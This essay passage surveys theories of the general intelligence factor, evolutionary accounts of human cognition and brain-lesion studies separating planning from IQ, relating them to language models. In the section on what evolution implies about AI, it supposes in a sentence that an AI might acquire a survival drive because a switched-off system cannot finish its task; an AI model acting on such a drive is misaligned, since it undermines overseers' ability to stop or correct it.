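In 2016, Kovacs and Conway proposed process overlap theory, which keeps Thomson's idea that tests share processes but drops the random selection. Verbal problems use verbal processes and spatial problems use spatial ones, but both also use executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. No single process is common to every problem, but executive processes are common to so many that a weakness in them lowers scores on most tests.

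Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, express this as a formula for the chance that a person solves a problem. Leaving out the labels for the person and the problem, it is

P = ∏ₗ [e^Sₗ / (1 + e^Sₗ)], where Sₗ = Σₘ aₗ(θₗₘ − bₗ)

The letter l stands for a domain, such as verbal or executive, and m for a process within it. θₗₘ is how good the person is at that process, bₗ is how difficult the problem is in that domain, and aₗ is how strongly success depends on ability. The expression in square brackets is the chance of coping with the problem's demands in one domain. Strength in one process can make up for weakness in another only within the same domain, because the formula adds abilities within a domain but multiplies the chances across domains.

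Suppose a person has a 90% chance of handling the verbal side of a problem and a 50% chance of handling the executive side. The chance of solving it is 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%. Perfect verbal ability would raise this only to 50%, but raising the executive chance to 90% would bring it to 81%.

The theory explains why working memory correlates so closely with fluid intelligence, since both depend on executive processes. Unlike Thomson's original version, it also explains why verbal tests correlate especially closely with one another. But Conway and colleagues admit that they cannot yet say which executive processes matter. Friedman and colleagues found that only updating predicted intelligence, which suggests that few of them may matter. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* (Frischkorn and von Bastian, 2021) reanalysed data from tasks that involve inhibition,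 shifting and removing items from working memory. General speed on these tasks was moderately related to fluid intelligence, so part of what looks like executive control may be speed.

Of these theories, this one is the most directly relevant to planning and execution, which rely on the same executive processes. People can hardly answer the questions on a reasoning test without these processes, so a high score is evidence that a person has them. It is much weaker evidence for a machine that gets the answers another way, as Sanghi and Dowe's program did.

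### What genetic studies add

In 2005 Robert Plomin and Yulia Kovas proposed that most genes involved in learning are "generalist genes". According to this hypothesis, most of the genes that affect one part of a skill, such as vocabulary, also affect its other parts, and many of the genes that affect reading also affect mathematics. The same genes contribute to both high ability and learning disabilities.

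Researchers can test this by comparing one twin's reading with the other twin's mathematics. Suppose the correlation is 0.45 in identical twins, who share all their genes, and 0.30 in fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. Sharing the other half raises the correlation by 0.15, so genes contribute twice that, or 0.30. If the correlation between the two skills in the same child is 0.60, genes account for half of it. Of the remaining 0.30, half would come from surroundings that the twins share, such as home and school, and half from influences that affect only one twin. The calculation assumes that identical twins do not grow up in more similar surroundings than fraternal twins.

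*The correlation between reading and mathematics ability at age twelve has a substantial genetic component* (Davis et al., 2014) combined twin comparisons with measurements of children's DNA. It estimated that shared genetic effects produce about half of the correlation, which is close to the result in the invented example.

*A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits* (de la Fuente et al., 2021) looked for a general factor in genetic data. The study used seven cognitive tests, each taken by between about 11,000 and 332,000 people, and measured how far the DNA variants that go with higher scores on one test also go with higher scores on the others. A single genetic factor accounted for an average of 58% of the genetic variation in test scores, ranging from 9% to 95% across the tests. One of the tests was a tower puzzle, which involves simple planning.

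A genetic general factor does not prove that there is a general ability. A genetic variant could instead affect a resource that every task uses, one of Thomson's bonds that happens to serve many tests, or even a single ability. In the mutualism example, raising K₁ from 3 to 3.5 also raised planning by 0.13, so a variant that acted directly only on mathematics would also be linked to planning in a genetic study.

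Partner choice can produce genetic correlations too. If people who are good at mathematics often have children with people who are good with words, the children tend to inherit variants that favour both. The two sets of variants then become correlated in the population, even if no variant affects both abilities. *Cross-trait assortative mating is widespread and inflates genetic correlation estimates* (Border et al., 2022) found that, across many pairs of traits, the more strongly one trait in a person correlated with the other trait in their partner, the higher the genetic correlation between the two traits tended to be. This relationship accounted for 74% of the variation in genetic correlation across the pairs of traits.

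This makes it likely that some published estimates of genetic overlap are too high, though it does not rule out genes that affect several abilities. Comparing siblings would help show how much of the overlap comes from such genes, because each child receives a random mixture of the same parents' DNA. Variants on different chromosomes are inherited independently, while a variant that affects two abilities still affects both.

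Genes also affect how far people get in education in ways that cognitive tests do not capture. *Investigating the genetic architecture of noncognitive skills using GWAS-by-subtraction* (Demange et al., 2021) took genetic data on the education of more than a million people and subtracted the part related to cognitive test performance. The remainder made up 57% of the genetic variation in educational attainment and was related to personality and to less risky behaviour. This fits the weak link between general ability and conscientiousness, and it suggests that much of what helps people stay in education is genetically distinct from test ability. However, the remainder includes everything the subtraction did not remove, so it may reflect family background as well as diligence.

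### Schooling and health

Schools teach reading and mathematics to the same children, so a good school improves both and a long absence harms both. Illness and poor nutrition can also hold a child back in every subject. Conditions like these affect scores on many tests but are not a general ability, and they could account for part of the correlation that Davis and colleagues did not attribute to genes.

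Surroundings can also magnify small differences. In William Dickens's example, a child who plays basketball slightly better than others gets better training and so improves further. Van der Maas and colleagues note that gains in one field can spread to another. For example, a pupil who does well in mathematics might be put in charge of the school's science fair and get practice in planning that classmates miss.

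Language models have no parents or childhood illnesses, so correlations produced by those causes do not carry over to them. Schooling has a closer counterpart in the choice of training data.

### Which theories the evidence cannot separate

Different theories can predict the same test correlations. Suppose all the correlations among sixteen tests are 0.51. Spearman's theory gives this result if every test has a loading of 0.71 on the general factor. Thomson's gives it if every test uses 51% of the bonds, and mutualism gives it if every ability helps every other with a strength of 0.05. A larger sample would not show which theory is right, because the three predictions are identical.

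The equivalence extends beyond this example. *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) describes the bonds model and the g model as "statistically indistinguishable", even though they imply very different things about how the brain works. Some versions of mutualism are not equivalent to any factor model, for instance those in which the abilities form a circle and each helps only the next.

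In *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a page of research notes, the statistician Cosma Shalizi suggests looking beyond correlations. If two factors determine the scores on ten tests, then apart from random error, everyone's scores lie on a plane within the ten-dimensional space of possible scores. If the mind has more bonds than there are tests, the scores don't have to lie on a plane. Shalizi says only that this idea might work.

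Each of the theories may also be partly right. Van der Maas and colleagues combine them in a single network in which abilities help each other grow, each test draws on several abilities, and some abilities, such as working memory, have more influence than the rest.

When people get better at one thing, the improvement often spreads only weakly, and mainly to related abilities. This counts against the idea that abilities draw on a large pool of bonds that practice can strengthen. It is compatible with mutualism, which needs only weak links between abilities, and with a general ability that practice does not change.

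## What natural selection rewarded

The competing theories of the general factor describe how abilities are connected in people alive today. They don't explain why humans can calculate, talk and plan so much more than other animals. Natural selection must be a large part of the explanation. If evolution produced these abilities together, that might suggest, but wouldn't prove, that they are inherently linked and that an AI system with one of them will have the rest.

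### From thinking to surviving offspring

The evolutionary argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection works through differences in how many surviving offspring animals have. A thought can affect that number only by changing what the animal does, or what others in its group do.
2. A large brain is expensive. Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, lists the energy that nerve tissue uses, the difficulty of giving birth to large-headed babies and the risk of injury from falls.
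3. Reasoning or speech that never improved anyone's actions would have brought these costs and no benefit, so selection would have worked against it.
4. When human ancestors became better at reasoning and speaking, they must therefore have been able to turn some of it into useful action, such as finding food or avoiding danger.

Reasoning well does not imply being able to act well. The third step depends on how humans evolved, but a developer can train a language model on correct answers alone, without having it act on them.

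The argument is also weaker for animals than it looks, because selection acts on the results of behaviour, whatever produced it. A squirrel that stores nuts survives the winter whether or not it knows that winter is coming. If Anyone Builds It's *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* explains that planning for winter takes a sophisticated brain, and that evolution could arrive at an instinct for hoarding far more easily. Useful behaviour therefore doesn't prove that a squirrel is planning, just as it doesn't prove that a commuter is, since the commuter may be repeating yesterday's route.

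### Two questions that are easy to merge

Explaining why humans as a species can do mathematics, talk and plan does not settle why people who are better than average at one of these tend to be better at the others.

Humans could need both language and planning to survive without good talkers being good planners. Hearts and lungs are a similar case. Selection favoured both, and neither is any use without the other. But the number of hearts a person has does not correlate with the number of lungs, because almost everyone is born with one heart and two lungs.

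Two traits can also vary together even if selection never favoured the combination. A mutation that slightly disrupts growth might make a person both shorter and worse at arithmetic, and height would then correlate with arithmetic skill in the population. Correlations among test scores likewise describe differences between individuals, so a good account of human origins may not explain them.

### Why humans have all these abilities

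The best-known account of human origins that covers all three abilities is the cognitive niche, which John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed in 1987 and Pinker later developed. Nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism that has evolved defences, such as speed, armour or poison. Most predators and grazers overcome these defences by evolving better weapons or livers that break down poison better, which takes many generations. Humans can invent a trap or a way to remove the poison within a lifetime, too quickly for the animals and plants they eat to evolve a response.

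Pinker illustrates this with the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's description of how the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon, hunt armadillos. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by the insects at its entrance. They fan smoke into it, watch where the smoke comes out and seal those exits with earth. Then they listen for movement underground and dig. On one hunt they dug several holes without success, so one man knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened for the knot. They marked the spot, measured the distance along the ground with the vine and found the armadillo at the first attempt. The hunt required causal reasoning, steps in the right order, recovery from failure and a group that could talk about what to do next.

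Language makes such knowledge more valuable in two ways. It lets people teach skills such as fishing. Unlike someone who gives away a fish, the teacher gives up little, and the learner may gain a great deal. Language also lets people make deals about the future, such as help with today's hunt in return for a favour next season. Such deals are hard to express in gestures, which mostly refer to things that are present.

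Pinker concludes that know-how, cooperation and language evolved together because each made the others more valuable. Some data support parts of this account. Across species, greater intelligence goes with larger groups, meat-eating and longer childhoods. Among hunter-gatherers, men do not produce as much food as they eat until they are 18, and their output peaks at 32, which fits the idea that hunting takes a long time to learn. Pinker also predicted that genes with specific effects on language or intelligence would show signs of past selection, and named a few that seemed to, including FOXP2, which causes problems with speech and grammar when it mutates. These were early results on a handful of genes. Even if they hold, they would show only that selection favoured language. The claim that it did so because language helped people plan and cooperate would still be plausible but unproven.

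In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) object that the account gives too much credit to individual reasoning. In 1846, ice trapped the two ships of Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition at King William Island. The crew had a large library and had set out with food for three years, but all eventually died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived there for almost a thousand years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing and hunt seals, and his whole crew survived.

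Franklin had far more men to feed than Amundsen, so a lack of know-how may not have been his expedition's only problem. A second case, from Greenland, avoids this difficulty. In the 1820s an epidemic killed the older, more knowledgeable members of a group of Polar Inuit. The survivors went without kayaks, bows and fish spears for about forty years. They remembered that these tools had existed and would have benefited from them, but could not work out how to make them. They began using the tools again as soon as visiting Inuit from Baffin Island showed them how to make them.

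Boyd and colleagues accept that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and causal reasoning, but they argue that even clever people cannot invent most of what they depend on. Much of what looks like one person's foresight is a procedure that others worked out over generations, and a person can follow it without knowing why it works.

### Why mathematics needs a separate explanation

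Formal mathematics is far too recent for selection to have shaped the brain for it. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, saw this as a serious problem. He thought hunter-gatherers had brains nearly as good as a philosopher's but no use for most of their mental ability. In 1870 he concluded that a superior intelligence must have guided human evolution.

Pinker observes that mathematics does not come naturally to people. In most times and places, they have had exact ideas only of "one" and "two", along with a general idea of "many" and a rough sense of larger amounts. He argues that they get further by reusing older abilities for thinking about space and force. English speakers say that a messenger went from Paris to Istanbul, that an inheritance went to Fred and that a meeting went from three to four o'clock, as if owners and times were places. People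 can also reason about ownership as they do about movement. If Michael gives Lisa a ball, she now owns it and did not before, just as a ball that moves is now in a place where it was not before. In algebra, a variable takes different values much as a moving object takes different positions.

Evidence suggests that people use spatial thinking to reason about abstract subjects and do not merely repeat old figures of speech. One child asked "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?", using a spatial word for time in a way the child is unlikely to have heard from an adult. In experiments, spatial reasoning also interfered with people's thoughts about time and ownership. These findings show that spatial and abstract thinking are connected in living people, but it is an inference that this connection explains how mathematics became possible.

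If this account is correct, mathematics and planning may be linked in people because both use an old ability to imagine objects moving and one thing causing another. A machine could do mathematics without that ability, as a pocket calculator does arithmetic.

### Selection for combinations

Selection can make two abilities vary together if having both helps more than you would expect from their separate benefits. Biologists call this correlational selection. Suppose each of two valleys has 100 people who are good at planning only, 100 at language only, 100 at both and 100 at neither, so the two skills are unrelated. In the first valley, each skill is useless without the other. In the second, each skill improves a person's chances by half, whether or not they have the other.

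| Survivors out of each 100 | Neither skill | Planning only | Language only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First valley | 40 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Second valley | 40 | 60 | 60 | 90 |

Among the survivors in the first valley, 120 of 200 are good planners, which is 60%. In the second valley it is 150 of 250, also 60%. The figures for language are the same. Both skills have become more common by the same amount in both valleys, but only the first valley now has a correlation between them. There, 40% of the survivors have both skills, where chance alone would give 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. The correlation is

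(0.40 − 0.36) / (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.17

In the second valley, exactly 36% have both skills, so the correlation is zero. Someone who knew only that both skills had spread could not tell which valley it was.

If different genes affect the two skills, sexual reproduction soon weakens the correlation between the skills. One generation of random mating halves the association between variants of genes on different chromosomes. The correlation would last only if selection kept favouring the combination or if many of the same genes affected both skills, as the generalist genes hypothesis proposes.

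Know-how and language make each other more valuable in the cognitive niche, but this doesn't necessarily lead to correlational selection, because people cooperate. A good planner can team up with a good talker, and both benefit without either having to be good at everything. Correlational selection remains a possible mechanism for these abilities, but there is no direct test of it, because nobody can test the planning and vocabulary of people who lived 100,000 years ago.

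### Mutation load

Another possible link is mutation load, the number of slightly harmful mutations that each person carries. Selection removes such mutations, but new ones keep appearing. Suppose a mutation appears in 1 of every 100,000 copies of a gene per generation and reduces each carrier's number of offspring by 1%. The two processes balance when about 1 copy in 1,000 has the mutation, because 0.00001 / 0.01 = 0.001. Everyone has two copies of each gene, so if 5,000 genes of this kind affect the brain, the average person carries ten such mutations. By chance, some people carry five and others fifteen.

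If the mutations harm many brain functions, people who carry fewer will tend to do better on every test. If mutation load accounts for a share s₁ of the variation in one ability and s₂ in another, and the remaining causes are unrelated, the correlation between the two abilities is √(s₁s₂). To produce all of the 0.48 correlation between arithmetic and vocabulary on the Wechsler scales, mutation load would have to account for about 48% of the variation in each, assuming equal shares, which is a lot for one cause.

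In *Evolution, Genes, and Inter-disciplinary Personality Research*, Penke, Denissen and Miller (2007) defended the view that differences in general intelligence come from this balance between mutation and selection. They proposed that differences in personality come instead from balancing selection, in which different levels of a trait are advantageous in different circumstances. A cautious person might do better in a dangerous place and a bold one in a safe place, so selection preserves both. If ability and personality do vary for different reasons, the near-zero correlation that Stanek and Ones found between general ability and conscientiousness would be less surprising.

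Some of Penke and colleagues' best evidence on intelligence came from the children of related parents. Relatives share DNA, so their children more often inherit the same harmful mutation from both parents. Mutation load should therefore lower these children's scores, and Penke and colleagues reported that data on intelligence fitted this prediction. However, they noted that strong natural experiments of this kind are rare. Families in which cousins marry may also differ from others in income or schooling, which makes a simple comparison hard to interpret.

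Their critics raised other objections. Timothy Bates complained of armchair theorising about evolution where researchers needed data. Matthew Keller argued that estimates of how genes combine their effects could not distinguish between the proposed kinds of selection, and Penke and colleagues largely conceded this. Anne Campbell suggested that personality differences might not affect reproduction at all. Penke and colleagues replied that a truly neutral trait should correlate with reproductive success at no more than about 0.0055, and that the few available studies had found much larger correlations. They called their model a working one that others should challenge.

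Nine years later, Penke revised this view in *The evolutionary genetics of personality revisited* (Penke and Jokela, 2016). He and Jokela concluded that differences in intelligence seem robust against mutations, perhaps because brain development has evolved to withstand them. They still thought balancing selection fitted the evidence on most personality traits. Mutation load is a testable explanation of why abilities vary together, but the evidence for it has weakened. It could not explain a link between abilities in language models, which have no genes.

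### Specialised modules or general mechanisms

Evolutionary psychologists also disagree about whether selection produced a general ability to solve problems. Tooby and his colleague Leda Cosmides argue that the mind consists mainly of specialised mechanisms, or modules, each of which evolved to solve one recurring problem, such as recognising faces or detecting cheats. They doubt general mechanisms because "jacks of all trades are masters of none" (quoted in Chiappe and MacDonald, 2003, *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*).

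A deeper difficulty is that an animal could do countless things at any moment, and a mind with only general mechanisms has no way to tell which problems matter or when it has solved one. Chiappe and MacDonald reply that motives supply this information. A hungry child can cry for a parent, try something that worked yesterday, copy somebody else or make an elaborate plan. Hunger determines what counts as success but not how to achieve it, so selection could have favoured any mental ability that helped find a method.

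They also argue that modules cannot explain how animals solve problems that their ancestors never met. Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string. To get it, a raven had to pull up some string with its beak, hold the string down with a foot and repeat this several times. Some birds did so soon after first seeing the string, apparently without gradual trial and error, and Heinrich thought that they had imagined the sequence in advance. A possible simpler explanation is that the ravens kept pulling because they saw each pull bring the meat closer.

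Other evidence comes from comparing many kinds of animals. Groups of birds with relatively large forebrains more often find new ways of getting food, and primate species whose higher brain regions make up more of the brain innovate and learn from each other more. House sparrows, for instance, have learned to open the automatic doors of a bus station. These comparisons make it likely that selection sometimes favoured general flexibility. But because they compare kinds of animals rather than individuals, they don't show that a sparrow that is good at one task is better than other sparrows at the next.

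Cosmides and Tooby accept that people can improvise solutions to new problems. They call this improvisational intelligence and think it comes from combining many specialised mechanisms. In *General Intelligence as a Domain-Specific Adaptation* (2004), Kanazawa objected that they had not explained how this combining works. He proposed that general intelligence is itself a module, specialised for rare, new problems such as a lightning fire beside the camp or a flooded river between a hunter and the rest of the band. He argued that it became important everywhere only because almost everything in modern life is new.

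Kanazawa predicted from this that intelligent people should be better at solving problems that are new in evolutionary terms, but no better at problems our ancestors faced regularly, such as choosing a partner or detecting a cheat. If he is right, we can infer little from a high test score about how well someone handles the older kinds of problem, which include much of dealing with other people.

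Psychologists can test the second prediction with a puzzle called the Wason selection task. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show an A, another letter, a 3 and a 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with an A has a 3 on its other side. The answer is the A and the 7, since an A behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 3 could. Only 10 to 20% of people get it right. They do much better when the same logic appears in a social rule, such as a minimum age for drinking alcohol. Cosmides took this as evidence of a module for detecting cheats.

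The psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman describes a test of Kanazawa's prediction in his Scientific American article *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?*. He and his colleagues gave people 70 reasoning problems of this kind. Some had arbitrary rules, such as "if the soda is diet, then it has to be in a purple container". Others concerned avoiding danger or exchanging favours, which our ancestors also had to do. More people solved the familiar kinds, as Cosmides and Tooby would expect. But people with higher general ability were more accurate on all three kinds, which contradicts Kanazawa's prediction. Kanazawa could still reply that reading puzzles on a computer is new, whatever the puzzles are about.

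Kaufman also questions the proposal's logic, because rare events that affect few people create little steady selection pressure. He thinks selection more likely favoured general reasoning in all situations too complex for a fixed response, including familiar ones such as life in a large group.

The two sides also disagree about how stable the environment was when humans evolved. Kanazawa describes the Pleistocene, the period from about 1.6 million to 10,000 years ago, as extremely stable. Chiappe and MacDonald describe it as a time of rapid and unpredictable changes in climate, which favoured flexibility. But their example is a record of ancient pollen from Europe, and humans evolved mostly in Africa.

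Settling whether natural selection produced separate mental modules or a general mechanism would not explain the positive manifold, the tendency of people who do well on one kind of cognitive test to do well on others. Separate modules could vary together because harmful mutations or poor nutrition affect many of them at once. A general mechanism could be so important that selection left almost no differences in it between people, and the correlations would then need another cause.

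### What evolution implies about AI

In the Scientific American essay *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate because the two evolved together in our violent primate ancestors. They give the example of female Asian elephants, which are highly intelligent but live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies. They also argue that AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they did not have to develop a survival instinct.

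Ability and motive are separate, as the example of the hungry child suggests. But an AI system might acquire something like a survival drive in other ways, because a system that is switched off cannot finish its task, and because language models learn from text by people who have such drives. People see long tasks through partly because they want food, money or respect, and an AI system that is excellent at answering questions may have no comparable motive to see a project through.

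Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, uses evolution to predict which jobs AI will take over first. It starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that formal reasoning is easy for computers and hard for people, while the reverse is true of seeing and moving. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that this is because evolution has had much longer to improve our ability to see and move. Epoch AI adds that evolution would only have improved a skill this much if it also mattered a great deal for survival or reproduction. Mathematics, programming and managing large organisations are recent skills that did not matter much in this way, so Epoch AI expects AI to take over much of that work before it can replace plumbers and surgeons.

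Epoch AI suggests that the less people differ in an ability, the more evolution has probably improved it. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as another person's, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. If this is right, people find mathematical skill impressive because evolution did so little to make everyone good at mathematics. Epoch AI calls its account speculative. The account fits the fact that fluent chatbots arrived before capable household robots, but that was already known when the essay appeared.

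Few animals appear to plan more than a few days ahead, and the obvious exceptions, such as beavers building dams and squirrels storing nuts, probably act on specialised instincts. Since long-term planning is useful but took evolution so long to produce, it may be hard to create, in which case AI systems should acquire it late. Epoch AI's reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion, that AI systems can catch up quickly because evolution has had little time to improve human planning. Formal mathematics counts against the pessimistic forecast, because it appeared even later than planning and no other species has it, yet computers were doing parts of it in the 1950s.

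Evolution may also be a poor model for AI training. Epoch AI estimates that storing the strengths of all the connections in a human brain would take about 100 terabytes, while the human genome holds less than a gigabyte. Genes can therefore specify only the brain's general design, its way of learning and some instincts, and each person has to learn the rest. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that when a generation of animals dies, everything its members learned is lost, apart from a slight shift in inherited traits. Training a language model is more like one person's learning than the evolution of a species, because it changes the strengths of the model's connections directly and the developer keeps the result.

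## Injuries and disorders that separate language, calculation and planning

A tumour, a stroke or a blow to the head can damage some of a person's abilities and spare others, even though those abilities developed together. Doctors have described people who talk fluently and do very well on intelligence tests but can no longer run their own lives, and others who have lost much of their language but can still calculate. Such cases test whether one ability requires another, at least in an adult brain.

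### EVR

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a man they called EVR, who had been careful and responsible at home and at work. When he was 35, surgery for a brain tumour damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. According to Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, EVR then lost his job because he had become unreliable and disorganised, and he went bankrupt after starting an ill-advised business. His long marriage ended, a new relationship with a disreputable partner soon failed, and he finally moved in with his parents.

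His scores were normal or superior on almost all the standard tests of language, intelligence, attention and executive function. Other patients with this damage often do well even on the Tower of London, a planning test (Tranel et al., 2007, *Impaired behavior on real-world tasks following damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*). So an inability to work out a sequence of moves doesn't seem to explain their problems in everyday life.

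They may instead have trouble judging what their options are worth. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player draws cards from four decks, and each card wins or loses money. Two decks make money in the long run and two lose it, but an exact tally is too hard to keep. Healthy players gradually move to the good decks, and they begin to show a stress response in their skin before they reach for a bad one. Patients with ventromedial damage keep drawing from the bad decks and do not show this response.

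These patients also give less weight to rewards that lie further in the future. Psychologists often describe such discounting with the formula

V = A / (1 + kD)

where V is what a reward is worth to the person now, A is its size, D is the delay and k is how steeply the person discounts. Suppose two people can have £60 today or £100 in thirty days. If k is 0.01 per day, the £100 is worth 100 / 1.3, or about £77, and the person waits. If k is 0.05, it is worth 100 / 2.5 = £40, and the person takes the £60. Both could do the arithmetic equally well in an exam, but only one of them would stick with a project that pays off next month.

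Patients with ventromedial damage also have trouble planning when a problem is open-ended and, unlike in a tower puzzle, they must think of the options themselves. Schneider and Koenigs describe experiments in which these patients had to find a flat or plan how to save money. They came up with fewer workable solutions than healthy people, and they also took longer in the flat search.

EVR is a single case, and doctors tend to publish striking cases, but larger samples support part of what this one suggests. In a study of 344 people that Schneider and Koenigs cite, poor performance on the gambling task was linked mainly to ventromedial damage, while poor performance on executive tests was linked to damage in two other frontal areas.

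### Errands and the Six Elements Test

Some patients pass every test in a doctor's office but are badly handicapped in everyday life, which Gilbert and Burgess call "Mesulam's mystery". Marsel Mesulam suggested in 1986 that the office may provide enough structure to hide such problems. In an office test, someone else chooses each problem, says when to start and puts the next one on the table.

In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, Shallice and Burgess (1991) removed much of this structure in a study of three people whose head injuries involved the front of the brain. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on a range of tests meant to detect frontal damage.

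In the Multiple Errands Test, the patients went to a shopping street in London with a list of things to do, such as buying a brown loaf and finding out how to send a postcard. They had to follow several rules, such as spending as little as possible. In the Six Elements Test, they had fifteen minutes to divide among six simple tasks. They could switch tasks whenever they liked, as long as they followed rules about the order of the tasks and the time for each.

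All three patients had severe difficulties with both tests. They did the errands less efficiently than healthy people and broke more rules, and they typically spent too long on one task. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as causes. They argued that the patients formed the right intentions but did not recall them later unless something in front of them served as a reminder. A page of sums, for instance, contains no cue to move on to the next task.

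The patients knew what they were supposed to do but failed to carry it out. A later finding by Tom Manly and colleagues fits this explanation. Patients taking a similar test divided their time better when the researchers played an occasional sound to interrupt their concentration.

Three patients is a small sample, and their injuries came from accidents, which often damage several parts of the brain. Tranel and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with nine patients whose damage was limited to the ventromedial area on both sides. They compared these patients with eight who had other prefrontal damage, seventeen with damage further back in the brain and twenty healthy people. The patient groups did not differ significantly in IQ or on standard executive tests.

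On the errands test, this time in a shopping mall, the nine patients with ventromedial damage made significantly more errors than the healthy people and the patients with damage further back. The groups did not differ significantly on the Six Elements Test. The ventromedial group attempted 3.7 tasks on average and the healthy group 4.9, but with so few patients this difference could have been chance. Damage to this area seems to impair people most on the least structured tasks, although the errands also took longer than the laboratory test and involved more distractions.

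### What a standard IQ test can miss

However, these patients may have become less intelligent after their injuries without the IQ tests detecting it. The Wechsler scales include vocabulary and general knowledge, which people learned years before and may keep after an injury. *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (Duncan, Burgess and Emslie, 1995) reports that patients with frontal damage who still had superior Wechsler IQs showed impairments of 20 to 60 points on tests of fluid intelligence. For a patient with a Wechsler IQ of 130, a gap of that size would mean a fluid score between 70 and 110.

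This considerably weakens the case for a dissociation. Fluid intelligence is the broad ability most closely related to the general factor, g, so if a patient has lost 40 points of it, their general ability has declined along with their ability to organise a day.

Roca, Parr and colleagues (2010), in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, tested how much the loss of fluid intelligence explains patients' poor performance on executive tests. They compared 44 patients with 33 healthy people of similar age, whose IQ was similar to the patients' IQ before injury, as estimated from a word test. If the loss of fluid intelligence is the whole explanation, a patient and a healthy person with the same fluid intelligence score should do equally well on an executive test.

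Psychologists have long used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test to measure planning and flexibility. People sort cards by colour, shape or number without being told which. After six correct cards in a row, the rule changes and they have to find the new one by trial and error. Roca and colleagues found that, after allowing for fluid intelligence, patients with frontal lobe damage did no worse on the test than people without such damage. The location of the damage within the frontal lobes also made no difference.

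The result also bears on the dispute between Spearman and Thomson. Suppose a fluid intelligence test adds up two separate executive abilities, X and Y, and a healthy person has 5 of each, for a total of 10. A patient whose injury has cut X to 2 can reach the same total only with a Y of 8. Patients should then do worse than healthy people with the same fluid intelligence on tests of one ability and better on tests of the other, and which ability is worse should depend on where the damage is. The card-sorting results did not show this pattern, which favours the view that card sorting and fluid intelligence depend on a common process. But the groups with damage in different places had only 7 to 14 patients each, so the study could have missed smaller differences.

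Other researchers dispute the explanation. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* reports that frontal patients scored 1.3 standard deviations below healthy people on verbal fluency, a test of listing as many words of a given kind as possible. Their scores on this test and the Stroop task remained significantly worse after the researchers adjusted for fluid intelligence. *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* reports that Tranel and colleagues found no link between frontal damage and lower scores on the matrix reasoning part of a newer Wechsler test.

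The location of the damage may explain some of this disagreement. Woolgar, Parr and colleagues, in *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*, traced the loss of fluid intelligence to damage in particular regions of the frontal lobes and the parietal lobes behind them. These regions belong to the multiple-demand network, which becomes more active when people do difficult tasks of many kinds. Comparing frontal patients with everyone else therefore mixes people whose injuries damaged this network with people whose injuries did not.

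### Which problems remain

Lower fluid intelligence did not fully explain the patients' poor performance on lifelike tasks. Roca and colleagues gave 21 of the patients a task set in an imaginary hotel, based on the Six Elements Test. Their deficit remained after adjustment for fluid intelligence, as did deficits in explaining proverbs and recognising social blunders.

Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, repeated the hotel task with 30 healthy people and 32 patients who had damage in various parts of the brain. Participants had nine minutes for three sorting jobs, such as alphabetizing name tags. They did not have enough time to finish any of the jobs and had to divide their time as equally as possible among them. A clock faced away from them, but they could check it whenever they liked. The score was the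 total of how far their time on each job differed from the ideal three minutes.

Patients were off by an average of 335 seconds and healthy people by 158. An error of 335 seconds could come from spending almost six minutes on one job and a little over three on the other two combined. The instructions already give the plan, so the task mostly measures whether people carry it out.

The published averages show roughly how much of the gap fluid intelligence explains:

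1. The patients had an average fluid IQ of 96 and the healthy group 107, a difference of 11 points.
2. Within the groups, fluid IQ and the hotel score correlated −0.34. The standard deviations within the groups were about 19 points and 213 seconds, so each extra IQ point went with 0.34 × 213 / 19, or about 3.8 fewer seconds of error.
3. Eleven points therefore account for about 42 of the 177 seconds between the groups, or roughly a quarter.

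This is an underestimate, because measurement error in the intelligence test shrinks the correlation in the second step. But even if the test's reliability were 0.8, the explained part would rise to just 52 seconds.

Patients also did worse on questions about everyday situations and on a test of switching between two simple tasks. They took 0.66 seconds longer to switch after twelve rounds of one task than after four, while healthy people were no slower after twelve. Both deficits also remained after Smith and colleagues allowed for fluid intelligence.

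Smith and colleagues looked for signs that these injuries had destroyed a separate faculty for organising things, and found none. The most impaired patients had damage scattered across the brain, and patients who were bad at one lifelike task were not reliably bad at the others. The researchers suggest that such tasks combine so many processes that damage almost anywhere in the brain can disrupt them. With about thirty patients, however, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.35 to be statistically significant, so a modest common cause could still exist.

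If Smith and colleagues are right, running errands successfully depends more on avoiding many possible mistakes than on a distinct ability. Good scores on separate, short problems would then be poor evidence that someone will succeed at a long one, even if they are good at every kind of problem it involves.

### ADHD in people with high IQs

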